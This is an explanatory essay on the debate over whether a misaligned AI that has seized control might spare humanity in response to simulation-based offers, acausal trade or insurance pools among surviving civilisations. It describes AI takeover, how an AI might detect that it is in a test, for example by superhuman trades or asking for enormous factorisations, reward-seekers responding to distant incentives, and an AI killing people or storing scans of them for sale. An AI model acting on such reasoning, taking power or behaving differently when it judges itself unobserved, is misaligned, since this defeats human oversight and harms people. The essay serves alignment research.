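In Matolcsi's simplest case, an AI wants paperclips and values every planet equally. It would lose one planet by sparing people in the real world and gain ten by sparing them in a simulation, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven.

But the AI may lose much more than a planet if sparing people delays its expansion into space. Ord estimates that a year's delay puts about three galaxies, or some 300 billion stars, out of reach. Even if the AI thought it was a million times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world, it would lose about 300,000 stars on average by sparing people, and gain ten planets. Matolcsi accepts that delay may be the main loss, and would raise the reward to well above whatever the AI expected to lose.

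Running more simulations wouldn't reduce the total that the survivors have to give the AIs. Soares discussed a case in which one world in a billion succeeds and its survivors run a trillion simulations. There would then be about a thousand simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should be 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. But if the survivors divide their whole universe among a trillion AIs, each gets a trillionth of it. At odds of a thousand to one, that is worth as much to the AI as a billionth of the real universe. If it would lose a hundred-millionth by sparing people, it should refuse. Running ten times as many simulations would make the odds ten times better but each AI's share ten times smaller, so the offer would be worth the same.

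Soares thinks the number of simulations makes no difference, because it cancels out and the survivors fall short by the same factor of ten as they would in an acausal trade. An AI that cares about the world beyond its senses chooses whatever leads to more paperclips in all of reality, and making more copies of the AI doesn't make any more paperclips. Habryka agrees. He thinks the sound part of the proposal is that humans could trade with AIs in other branches, and that simulating an AI millions of times is mostly a distraction.

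Matolcsi concedes that for an AI that maximises expected paperclips, a million prizes of ten planets are worth no more than one prize of ten million planets. He would still choose the million prizes, because the simulations probably use few resources compared with the payment, and they might persuade an AI that reasons less well. He thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will follow something like causal decision theory. An AI might also just act on whether it thinks it is probably in a simulation, and then the number of simulations would matter a great deal. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) presents a formal model in which the number of tests matters in a similar way. The AI can't tell whether its task is real or a test, and adding tests helps its overseer to screen out a misaligned AI or discipline its behaviour.

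Soares replied that relying on a particular kind of foolish AI is no more helpful than hoping for an aligned one, since people are about equally able to produce either. Another commenter argued that an AI that fell for such arguments would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans might be the first simulators such an AI thought of, and could get their concession before anyone else made a demand.

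### An AI that only wants to survive

Some AIs might want little more than to survive, to protect their reward signal, or to finish one large but limited task. Such an AI would care much more about not being switched off in a simulation than about gaining an extra galaxy. Matolcsi thinks humans could therefore ask much more of it. They would ask it to build a successor that is aligned with humanity but committed to protecting the old AI, and then hand over power. In the simulations, an AI that did this would always survive. One that spared people but kept power would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25% chance.

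Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of survival in the real world if it keeps power and a 95% chance if it hands power over. Its overall chance then depends on the probability it assigns to being in one of these simulations.

| What the AI does | Chance of survival if a simulation is 1% likely | Chance of survival if a simulation is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harms people | 98.26% | 62% |
| Spares people and keeps power | 98.51% | 74.5% |
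| Hands over power | 95.05% | 97.5% |

With these numbers, the AI should spare people even if it thinks it is only 1% likely to be in a simulation. It should hand over power if it thinks the chance is above about 7%.

The number of simulations matters to an AI that does not trade acausally, because survivors need very few resources to keep an AI running and can run more simulations without reducing the reward. If one world in ten succeeds and each of those worlds runs one simulation, 10% of all takeovers happen in simulations. If each runs a hundred, 92% do.

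The larger bargain has a serious weakness. If an AI would hand over a universe for a better chance of survival, every civilisation that can run simulations has a reason to make it an offer, and humans would have to compete with all of them. Matolcsi accepted this criticism and now thinks the larger bargain will probably fail. The AI might still spare people, because that requires much less of it.

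### When an offer becomes a threat

In decision theory, a threat is a commitment to harm another agent, at a cost to oneself, unless it complies. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* considers such a threat against an AI that cares only about its own reward. Humans who survive in a few worlds would simulate the AI many times and give it zero reward whenever it betrayed them. Soares argues that an AI following logical decision theory would ignore the threat, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. He also says humans can't justify the threat by hoping it might work, because to influence such an AI they would have to be willing to carry it out even if they knew it would achieve nothing.

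An agent that refuses an offer ends up no worse off than if nobody had made it. Matolcsi's plan is clearly an offer to the paperclip AI, because if the AI refuses, it still gets every paperclip it would have made in the real world. Matolcsi also wants every AI in a simulation to benefit from having existed, which is partly why even an AI that harms people gets a server or some chance of survival. He objects to threats mainly on moral grounds.

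The plan is less clearly an offer to the AI that wants to survive. Without simulations, that AI has a 99% chance of survival. If half of all takeovers happen in simulations, its chance falls to 62% if it harms people, and to 97.5% even if it does everything the simulators want. An AI that averages over all its copies would prefer that humans had never thought of the plan. Soares therefore regards the plan as a threat to any AI that weighs its experiences by the number of its copies. Matolcsi instead compares each simulated AI with one that never existed, so he counts even a 25% chance of survival as a benefit.

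Whether an AI resists may therefore depend on which comparison it makes. An AI that follows logical decision theory and averages over its copies would probably refuse on principle. An AI that reasons causally might dislike the plan just as much, but it has no policy of resisting threats, so it would comply if that improved its odds.

One commenter doubted that AIs that don't trade acausally would be common, since even humans don't respond to threats as causal decision theory recommends. The commenter also warned that mature superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi replied that he had used the word "bamboozle" because Soares did, and that the plan involves no trick, since humans in successful worlds would really give the promised reward.

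### Telling a simulation from the real world

In Soares's essay, an imagined opponent suggests training a young AI in increasingly realistic games, so that it can never tell whether it has reached the real world. Soares replies that it could tell, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could build and is the first world that convincingly explains where the AI and its hardware came from. The AI could also make some superhumanly good stock trades and study the market's reaction, which may be very hard to fake without simulating the traders' brains. Or it could ask for the factors of certain enormous numbers, which are easy to check but take huge computing power to find.

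These tests would probably expose a simulation that humans ran today, but Matolcsi relies on a civilisation that controls many galaxies. It could simulate the traders or factor the numbers, and it could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its reasoning. The AI doesn't know how much computing power exists outside its world, or whether the physics there is the same, so it has little basis for judging what a simulator couldn't do. Under the plan's rules, the AI also loses the prize if it starts testing before it has bound itself.

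Soares also repeated his argument about payments, that survivors would mostly pick AIs that never existed. He compared their task to inventing an arrangement of gas that has spread from one corner of a chamber to fill the whole space. A plausible arrangement is easy to invent, but almost none of the invented ones would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, nearly all the civilisations that simulators invented would be ones that physics never actually produces. An AI that knew enough about which worlds really arise might then be able to recognise its own as real.

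Matolcsi replied that the AI would find this at least as hard as the simulators did. Suppose it knows only that half of all civilisations succeed at alignment and that each successful one simulates two takeovers. Then there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so it should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation. Learning the strength of its planet's gravity or the name of its maker shouldn't change this estimate, because it can't tell whether such details are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones.

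Another commenter thought an ideal reasoner would still prefer to believe that its world was real, because that is the simpler explanation. If the reasoner assumes it is in a simulation, it has to describe a universe and also specify where in that universe the simulation is running. Matolcsi answered that the AI has to locate itself either way, and that specifying Earth takes about as much information as specifying the planet where the server is.

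Soares later accepted that the simulators could avoid the problem by using real aliens. They could hide from a civilisation that had evolved in their territory and wait for it to launch a misaligned AI. He still thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented world, and that simulators who couldn't would have much less influence. His objection is weaker for a young AI, which has to decide while it is still far less capable than the simulators.

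Matolcsi suggests a few ways to make the AI less sure of its conclusions. The humans could simulate an Earth in a much smaller universe, which would give an AI reason to suspect that a far larger one exists outside and that even a tiny share of it is worth having. They could simulate civilisations that are worse at cooperating than ours, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans couldn't conclude that all humans fail. They could also make a simulated AI miscalculate humanity's chances, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own calculation, though Matolcsi isn't sure it would be ethical to tamper with a mind in this way.

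An AI might also dismiss the argument about simulations entirely. Matolcsi points out that some people are shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up anything tangible because of such an argument. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would struggle to take over the world, but he admits nobody knows how an AI would think.

### What the simulators might want

Even an AI that believes it is in a simulation has to guess what the simulators reward. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. He thinks people assume the simulators want kindness because people would like that to be true.

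Matolcsi thinks the AI can do better than guess at random about who might be simulating it and what they would reward. It would consider who has a reason to simulate Earth just before an AI takeover, and the descendants of humans who solved alignment are obvious candidates. It may also have read essays like his, which are evidence that some people want to run these tests. Working out what they would reward would be much like its training, in which it learned to predict which answers people would like. The AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it ignored them all, but he considers this unlikely.

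A commenter asked why humans should be the only species to run such simulations. If crows or whales might have evolved to build AI and run their own, the commenter argued, humans should stop mistreating them in case one of those species is watching. Matolcsi thinks animals deserve good treatment anyway, but he sees an important difference. Some of the people who run the simulations may remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families, whereas crows fifty million years ago did not worry about losing a war with the primates or wish for a way to protect crows in worlds where they lost.

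Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations to reassure its younger self, and that it would need fewer than humans because AIs win in more worlds. Suppose humans succeed in one world in a thousand and run a billion simulations there. If the AIs in the other 999 each run 100 million, humans run only about 1% of the simulated takeovers. The AI's simulations could also be short and crude, as long as they were good enough to fool a young AI.

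Matolcsi replied that the AI would need fewer resources to run the simulations than to reward its simulated copies for refusing. Those rewards would have to be better than the ones humans would give for sparing people. If the AI gave no rewards, its simulations wouldn't change the young AI's decision. The young AI would know that it was probably in one of them, but nothing it did there would matter, so it should consider only the remaining cases. Among those, human simulations would still outnumber real takeovers by about a million to one.

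A paperclip AI can't solve this by promising paperclips to its copies, because it would make those paperclips no matter what the copies chose. An AI that values its own survival can make a real promise, since it could conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and let every copy live forever. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he still expects such an AI to spare people, because it would lose very little by doing so and might be in a simulation that humans are running.

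### Rewards from a distance

Training could produce an AI that cares a great deal about what a simulator might do, such as a reward-seeker, which has learned to want the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an example of training that instils the wrong goal. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

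Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes reward-seekers, which try to score well over a whole training episode, from AIs that care only about the result of a single action and may be less likely to take over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that many AIs of this general kind would be satisfied with something that takes few or almost no resources to provide. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for what it is currently doing, so an offer of ten planets might not interest it. Simulators could instead give it a high score, which would take far fewer resources.

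The February 2026 essay *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* links to Matolcsi's. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* uses the term "remote-influenceability" for an AI's tendency to respond to a distant party that can credibly increase its reward. The AI would need to reason well and understand the world and the other actors in it extremely well. It could then behave like a schemer, an AI that hides its aims until it can seize power, without being one in the usual sense.

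After a takeover, a reward-seeker could set its own score as high as it liked, unless someone outside its world controlled the score. It would have little use for the resources it gave up by sparing people, so even a small chance of being in a simulation might persuade it to spare them. But an AI that can be swayed this way could also make a takeover more likely. A future misaligned AI could promise high scores to any earlier AI that had helped it gain power, and a reward-seeker would have to decide whose promise to believe.

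### Creating minds to test an AI

The simulations might contain billions of people who can suffer. Matolcsi thinks the simulations' creators should make sure that everyone in them is eventually glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the worlds with "p-zombies", which act exactly like people but have no experiences, or with characters played by willing actors from outside. If the AI could detect either of these, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through. He acknowledges that some people believe certain harms can't be made up for.

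The AI itself can't be an actor, because the simulators need to see its choice. They also can't simulate only AIs without experiences, because then any AI that knew it was conscious could conclude that its world was real and do what it liked to the people there. Matolcsi therefore thinks the simulators would have obligations to every AI they created, including those that killed everyone in their simulated worlds.

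His rule leaves a gap in the plan. An AI might be constantly miserable but still want to keep existing so that it could make paperclips. Since humans who followed the rule would never create such a mind, it could infer that its world was real and kill people without fear of losing a prize. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would rather accept the gap than create miserable minds to close it.

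A commenter suggested predicting what AIs would do without simulating them, which might avoid creating minds that suffer. Matolcsi isn't sure anyone could accurately predict such a complex agent without creating experiences in the process. Even if they could, prediction alone would persuade only AIs willing to trade acausally. A causal reasoner has no reason to care about a prediction unless it thinks it might be inside the process that produces it. To persuade a conscious causal reasoner, the simulators would therefore have to be willing to create other conscious AIs like it.

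## Could the worlds that survive afford to pay, and would they?

Acausal trade and Matolcsi's simulations both rely on people in worlds where alignment succeeded. If those worlds have too little measure, their inhabitants can't offer an AI enough to spare anyone, even if they hand over everything they own. Soares argues that this measure can be wildly different from the probability that humanity solves alignment, which is an obvious way to estimate it.

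### A 20% chance is not 20% of branches

Suppose a researcher gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment. She might think the outcome depends on luck, so that about one in five of the branches leading from today will succeed. Or she might be unsure whether humanity can solve the problem at all, in which case nearly all branches will succeed or nearly all will fail. Soares guesses that the outcome is already overdetermined and that people just don't know which outcome it is. Similarly, he would give better than one-in-a-billion odds that something can travel faster than light, but he doesn't infer that one photon in a billion does.

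An AI that has taken over may be able to work out how hard alignment was. If it was far beyond humanity's ability, the AI will conclude that there are almost no surviving worlds to trade with, however hopeful people used to be. An updateless AI might ignore that knowledge and use the 20% figure anyway, but an AI that cares only about branches that exist would not.

Soares uses quantum coin tosses to show how quickly the share of branches that survive can shrink. If a doomed civilisation would have succeeded only had a series of chance events all gone its way, each with a probability of one half, then every event halves that share. With 75 events, the share is 2⁻⁷⁵, or one in 3.8 × 10²². If the survivors gave up all of the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars that Ord puts within reach, an AI with linear returns would value the payment at between a fortieth of a star and two and a half stars.

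Soares later explained that 75 is roughly the point where survivors would have to trade a whole universe for one star, and that he never meant it as an estimate of how unlucky humanity is. But an AI loses far more than a star by sparing people, so the survivors would run out of resources long before that point. The table shows how much they would have to give the AI for a month's delay if it has no rivals.

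| Lucky events needed | Branches that survive | What survivors must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000016% of their universe |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.0016% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 1.6% |
| 36 | 1 in 69 billion | Slightly more than they have |
| 75 | 1 in 3.8 × 10²² | 570 billion universes |

If the AI has rivals 100 million light years away and would lose a year, 25 lucky events are already too many.

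### Illnesses, births and malaria

Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that the outcome could be so insensitive to luck. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagines that a nuclear attack on Taiwan halts chip development, while the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises the experiments, which succeed. Events like these could affect whether anyone solves alignment without changing any fact about computer science, and he doubts that their combined probability is as low as 2⁻⁷⁵.

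Greenblatt used Soares as an example. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that if he had never existed, the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. Anyone who thought his effect was much smaller than that might advise him to work on something else. Tiny chance events determined which child his parents conceived, so a single quantum coin toss 35 years ago could have decided whether someone as useful as Soares was born. One toss can therefore change the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion, and 75 tosses should be able to change it by more.

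For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt supposes that ten tosses could spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the extra week would still change the odds by one in ten trillion.

Both are meant as lower limits and are vastly larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, but they aren't both large enough for the trade. If one branch in ten billion survived, the survivors could still pay for a month's delay, but if only one in ten trillion did, they would need 150 universes to pay for it.

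Matolcsi also thinks Soares's pessimism is inconsistent with his career. If chance events over the last 50 years could change the probability of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's life's work can't change it by more either, because his conception was one of those events. He would then do more good by buying bed nets to protect people from malaria. Another commenter replied that people can have reasons to join a large effort even if their contribution makes no difference, much as they have reasons to vote.

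Soares answered that he doesn't know which kind of world he lives in. He works on alignment for the sake of worlds where people's choices can affect the outcome, and those may not be the worlds where an AI ends up killing everyone. He also said that chance could produce a substantially different population over 50 years, though not over a few years.

An example with invented numbers shows why his position is consistent. Suppose Clara is 80% sure that alignment is hopeless and succeeds in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, 19% sure that it is easy and nearly always succeeds, and 1% sure that it succeeds in half of them. That 1% gives her a good reason to work on alignment. But if an AI does take over, the probability is more than 99% that she was in a hopeless world, where the survivors have too little to trade for her rescue. Greenblatt saw this gap in his own argument, which averaged over hopeful and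 hopeless possibilities even though the trade depends on how many branches survive in each.

The same example also supports Matolcsi's argument. An AI as ignorant as Clara will think there is about a 0.6% chance that its world was finely balanced and that plenty of survivors exist. For an AI that would lose a year with rivals nearby, that chance justifies sparing people if those survivors offer just 0.0005% of their universe. Soares's argument therefore works best against an AI that already knows its makers never stood a chance when it decides whether to shelter people, which it has to do within months of taking over.

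### When the branches split

The number of lucky events a doomed civilisation needed depends on how early they could have begun. Soares thinks 75 would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago. If Earth is utterly doomed and they began today, his best guess is that 75 would be too few, though he hasn't thought about it much and is open to argument. People who can already hear self-replicating factories approaching would need far more. As a very rough rule, he suggests counting the additional information people would need to build an aligned AI.

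Anyone hoping that other versions of humanity will rescue them therefore faces a dilemma. Branches that split off at the last moment contain almost identical people who would remember the same friends, but nearly all of them are dead too. Branches that split off generations ago may have many more survivors, but those survivors are strangers with an enormous number of other lost populations to care about.

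People may quickly stop caring about their counterparts in other branches. Soares once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and lament that a different person would get to eat it. Greenblatt expects people to care more than this, because many people over 50 would exist in both of two branches that split 35 years ago and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guesses that they would value those people at least a tenth as much as if the branches had never diverged.

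Matolcsi points out that the number of lost populations doesn't matter, because a larger family of branches contains more survivors as well as more victims. If one branch in a thousand succeeds, each successful branch has about a thousand others to rescue, whether the family contains a million branches or a trillion. An early split therefore harms the trade only if success is rarer among those branches or their people care less about us.

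Soares illustrates the hopeful case with dath ilan, a fictional Earth whose people cooperate much better. Suppose one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and survives, while the rest resemble Earth and die. The survivors could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion dead civilisations and spend a millionth of their universe on it. The coins would land differently in different branches, so each dead civilisation would receive a quadrillionth of a universe on average. That is worth about ten million stars, but is 15,000 times too little to cover a month's delay.

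Matolcsi likes to think that our own willingness to pay would help save us, since it is evidence that people elsewhere are willing too. Soares compares this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the fireman may think a little alike, but the child deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for a civilisation like dath ilan, but not for branches containing genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions would be much more like ours.

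### Finding the right civilisation to rescue

Soares had another reason to doubt that distant survivors could help. They would have to distinguish civilisations that had actually died from ones that merely seem plausible. He guessed that even after they used vast resources on this, at least 50 yes-or-no questions would remain unanswered. Each unanswered question halves the payment that reaches any real civilisation. If only one branch in a billion survives, that adds another 30 halvings, and after 80 halvings a whole universe would be too little to buy one star. He thought there could easily be a thousand unanswered questions.

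After a long exchange in which neither persuaded the other, Matolcsi offered to bet Soares $100 that he was right, with one to three judges they both trusted deciding the matter. Soares agreed to the stake. While they were working out the terms in private, Matolcsi convinced him that his own argument was wrong, so they never needed the judges. Soares has since marked two comments making the argument as no longer endorsed on his LessWrong comment page, *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*.

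It was a mistake to count only what reaches the AIs that really took over. Suppose survivors simulate AIs drawn from a long list of plausible ones, most of which never existed outside a simulation. A real AI can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If all the AIs in this position spare people, together they control more of reality than if they all refuse, so each should expect to gain. The list's inaccuracies don't matter as long as the AIs can't recognise them or predict that real AIs want different things from simulated ones.

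The commenter dxu still thought Soares's original argument was sound for an ideal reasoner, which could detect any difference between its world and the ones physics produces. But dxu was less sure that the argument applied to a reasoner with limited powers. Soares thought this didn't matter, because the survivors could use real aliens instead of an invented world.

### Selling people to aliens

The concession didn't change Soares's view that the scheme is a roundabout way of buying an AI's makers from it. Suppose survivors find aliens whose AI has just taken over. Under Matolcsi's plan, they hide, watch whether the AI leaves its makers one star, and give it two stars if it does. Soares says they could more simply introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the other. Either way, the AI ends up one star richer and its makers have a star to live on.

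If aliens predictably make such purchases, an AI has a reason to keep its makers, or scans of their brains, until it meets a buyer. Soares expects these sales to affect what people experience after a takeover far more than payments from other branches of humanity would. But he thinks it would be fair to say that an AI had killed everyone if it saved them to disk and sold the copies.

The amount offered matters more than this example suggests. An AI that delays its expansion for a month to scan everyone loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars, so it wouldn't do this in exchange for one star. It could instead scan a few thousand people without noticeable delay and let the rest die. The AI could also wait a very long time for a buyer. If the nearest aliens are 100 million light years away and both sides set out now at close to the speed of light, they won't meet for 50 million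 years, and until then the scanned people may exist only as stored data.

Thinking of the trade as a sale also changes who the buyers are likely to be. Soares notes that humans who say they would rescue aliens from a hostile AI don't usually add "only if the aliens would have done the same for us." They would be acting from kindness. Aliens who buy humans may likewise be following their own wishes, whatever those are, instead of honouring a bargain. Soares conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of buyers acting from obligation is vanishingly small.

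Matolcsi thanked him for the concession but still wants humans to run simulations as well as buy doomed aliens. An AI may eventually discover that there are no friendly aliens within its reach, and so no buyers for anyone it spares, but it would still have to consider that it might be in a simulation.

### An insurance pool

Greenblatt proposes a way for civilisations to rescue each other even if the survivors aren't human. In his example, three planets each have a 50% chance of losing control to a misaligned AI. The inhabitants of each planet would give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid dying, so they agree that whoever keeps control will pay any misaligned AI on the other planets to spare its makers. If the planets' fates are independent, everyone survives unless all three lose control, so each civilisation's risk of death falls from 50% to 12.5%.

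The insurance doesn't require an explicit agreement. An updateless civilisation that survives would contribute even after learning that it no longer needed insurance, and would refuse to rescue any civilisation that wouldn't have contributed. Greenblatt thinks even people who put their chance of losing control at 80–90% would want to join, although more competent civilisations would require a larger contribution from them.

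Soares doubts that the surviving civilisations would agree to share insurance with us. People wouldn't share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. They might donate to his medical fund, but that would be charity. Competent civilisations could similarly work out that their own risk had always been low and humanity's had always been high.

Greenblatt replies that the smoker should have joined at ten, before he took up smoking. A civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it is competent is in the same position as that ten-year-old, and would rather agree to the pool before finding out. Greenblatt compares this to a version of counterfactual mugging, the bet in which an updateless agent pays $100 after losing a coin toss. In his version, a digit of pi replaces the coin. Players could look up the digit and refuse to pay if they lost, but players who do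 that never receive the prize.

Soares thinks this makes the policy look like a contract that is void if anyone reads the fine print. A competent civilisation would be suspicious, and could probably find better uses for its insurance budget. For example, if a few of its own citizens might launch an AI too early, it could work out exactly what that AI would want and offer it a trade directly. Greenblatt answers that nobody would be tricked. Soares himself seems to give humanity about a 15% chance of avoiding takeover, so humanity would have a real chance of being one of the civilisations that pay.

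The commenter James Faville also thinks the deal could work even if humanity survives in only a small share of worlds. He expects the aligned AI that humanity builds, if it succeeds, to do the bargaining, since people today can't make their decisions depend on what aliens do. Other civilisations could consider the physical facts of human history while ignoring the facts about computer science that determine whether such a history ends well. They would then treat humanity's promise as having a 15% chance of being kept, even if it later turned out that almost no branches succeeded. This helps only if the other civilisations are willing to trade with partners who may never exist.

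An insurance pool works best when its members' misfortunes are unrelated. Soares sees a decent chance that nearly all the civilizations in this pool would fail together, because a problem that is far too hard for us may also be too hard for aliens who seem about as competent as we are. Some of the probability he puts on our dying comes from worlds where dath ilan, a fictional and more competent civilization, could have coped but Earth was nowhere close. In those worlds, pooling with similar aliens might be little better than pooling with every branch of humanity since about 10,000 BC.

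Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is too hard for every civilisation in the pool, and that otherwise each fails independently with a probability of one in six. Each civilisation still has a 50% chance of failing, as in Greenblatt's example, but pooling cannot reduce its risk of death below 40%, even with a million members.

Greenblatt accepts that the failures are highly correlated but thinks a few successes would be enough. Even in the worst tenth of the possibilities in which we fail, he expects more than 0.1% of the civilisations that seem about as competent as ours to keep control. At that rate, each survivor could cover a year's delay for all the others, even with rivals nearby, by giving up about 0.003% of its universe. Neither he nor Soares has a way to measure the correlation. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that, if simple kindness from other civilisations hadn't already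 secured most of the rescues, there was a 35% chance that insurance would matter, or 20% given Soares's greater pessimism.

### Who would want to pay

Even survivors who could afford the trade might not want it. Soares expects some competent civilisations to pay. They would look for points where their own history could have gone wrong, and would accept being slightly poorer if the branches where it did go wrong also survived. He is less optimistic that they would spend as much as a millionth of their wealth on doomed species in general.

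Total utilitarians would refuse the trade if they thought wellbeing always rose in proportion to resources, since the trade leaves humans with fewer resources overall. Habryka doesn't plan to use his own share of the universe this way, and thinks anyone who did would probably be making a mistake by their own values.

Matolcsi answers that the survivors don't all have to agree. If they divided their universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it, the share he estimates the AI would lose from a year's delay. The number of people who would have to contribute everything they owned depends heavily on the assumptions.

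| Share of worlds that succeed | A month's delay, no rivals | A year's delay, rivals nearby |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1 person | About 2,200 people |
| One in a thousand | About 120 people | About 240,000 people |
| One in a million | About 120,000 people | About 240 million people |

In practice, many more people could each give a small part. Matolcsi intends to contribute, and thinks a utopia would be odd if nobody wanted to contribute or nobody was allowed to. He was also annoyed that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children would decline to spend a hundred-millionth of their resources to prevent it.

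### Saving people more cheaply

Survivors who want lost people to live could use far fewer resources by recreating them than by trading with an AI to spare them. The commenter TsviBT suggested simulating many possible worlds, finding people who are about to die, and bringing them into the survivors' universe. Habryka similarly suggested rebuilding Earth as a reserve, which seemed to him a lot easier than trading with an AI to leave the original alone. Soares thinks the members of an insurance pool might do the same, since they could run a copy of a civilisation without giving up resources in a deal with whatever killed it.

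Whether this is a substitute depends on what the survivors value. Another commenter argued that no consistent set of human values would favour Matolcsi's trade in particular. Survivors who want some version of Earth's society to continue already have that in the branches where alignment succeeded. If they want as many such societies as possible, they should create new ones, and they have no reason to stop at one for each lost Earth.

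Matolcsi thinks the commenter is probably right, and says arguments like this have made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he compares his moral views to a parliament, where the members who simply don't want his friends and their children to die still hold far more than one seat in a hundred million, enough for him to set aside a few planets for a rescue. Greenblatt thinks the ordinary view is that only the original world counts. People with that view have a reason to offer an AI resources to spare someone, since a copy elsewhere wouldn't prevent the death.

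### Promises to be kept after the danger has passed

Matolcsi worries that he will change his mind. He is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he knows, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent that seems obviously worthwhile. But if he survives, his friends will be safe, and in a million years he may have become a total utilitarian who sees no point in trading ten planets for one. He therefore wanted to commit in advance, and described this as his present self yelling at his future self to rescue the others anyway.

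In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against making this commitment now. He thinks acausal trade could be dangerous, and that people should promise only to consider the argument carefully once they are safe. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that a commitment was possible, because nothing anyone does today could bind the people who survive the transition. He compared Matolcsi to a child yelling at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore him. Ben Pace replied that he had known a few adults who kept such promises, though he wouldn't believe most people who made one.

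Matolcsi then considered a smaller demand. He thought that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures would usually keep the promise as a rich adult. Dai objected that such a small fraction hardly matters to people today because they get less and less from each extra dollar, partly because they run out of good ways to use it. Future utilitarians could turn every extra galaxy directly into something they valued, so they would miss a hundred-millionth much more.

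Anthony DiGiovanni asked why Dai would expect his future self to follow updateless decision theory, which also involves sticking to plans that are no longer beneficial. Dai said he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew. If his future self followed something like it, he said, it would be because he judged it right at the time, not because of an earlier promise.

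Matolcsi settled on a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he lives to see it, he promised to remember how frightening the present was. He would then argue for the scheme, and if necessary spend a significant part of his own resources on it, provided nobody has found a serious new objection and the only loss is a small fraction of the universe. He invited others to make the same promise so that a future AI could find evidence that people meant it.

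An AI could still accept an uncertain offer. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that survivors will keep their word, they have to offer a thousand times as much. If one world in ten succeeds and the AI would lose a year with rivals nearby, this larger offer is about 0.03% of the survivors' universe. Doubts about whether survivors would keep their word therefore matter much less than doubts about how many survivors there are.

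But Greenblatt, who had at first thought commitments were rarely necessary, noticed a problem of timing. An AI gives up the most for people's sake during and just after the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting what a distant civilisation will do. If its decision doesn't depend on whether the survivors would really compensate it, they gain nothing by doing so, and an AI that understands this will expect nothing from them. Greenblatt thinks a well-specified binding commitment might solve the problem, though it would save us only if people in other branches, or aliens, made similar commitments.

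## Would the highest bidder want people left alive and free?

Even if buyers exist and can offer enough in return, and the AI trusts them to deliver it, people would survive only if the buyers wanted them to. An AI with no feelings about humans would sell them to a buyer who wanted to keep them as exhibits as readily as to one who wanted to rescue them.

The comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describe several possible buyers. Altruists want humans to have what humans want, which for most people would mean staying alive and free, perhaps with a star system of their own. Collectors want a pristine copy of humanity in storage. Some might care about humans but dislike the idea of a population stunted by millions of years in poor conditions, while others would just find humans interesting. Zookeepers would give people a pleasant life but arrange it partly for their own purposes.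 Many other agents would have no interest in humans and would pay the AI for something else.

Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that the altruists would win. He gives a 75% chance that trade would lead AIs to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. The commenter who described the collectors thought even 10% was too high a chance that an AI would preserve humanity for trade in a way that let people straightforwardly survive.

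### Offers that don't compete

Soares objected that the offer from Greenblatt's insurance pool would have to look better to the AI than the other deals available to it. That is true only of deals that exclude one another, because an AI with linear returns would accept any trade in which it gained more than it lost. An offer that has nothing to do with humans competes with the pool's only if it requires the same planet or the same month. For example, a buyer who wanted the AI to reach the most distant galaxies as early as possible would have to outbid everyone who wanted it to wait while people got to safety.

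The AI can also accept most offers for people's minds at once, because it can copy a scan of a mind and sell it to as many customers as it likes. The highest bid matters for what the AI can't copy, which is people's original bodies and the time it takes to protect them.

### Scan first, sell later

The AI has to decide what to do with people before it has built its largest computers. It may not know who will bid, how far apart the bids will be, or whether aliens and acausal trading partners exist. The commenter argued that it should therefore scan people and store the scans, which it could sell to the widest range of customers. It could also rebuild people's bodies and even the solar system for a buyer who wanted them. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on the original solar system continuing without a break, which the commenter found a weirdly specific thing to care about. Having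 more kinds of customer would also raise the price, because altruists would have to bid against other buyers.

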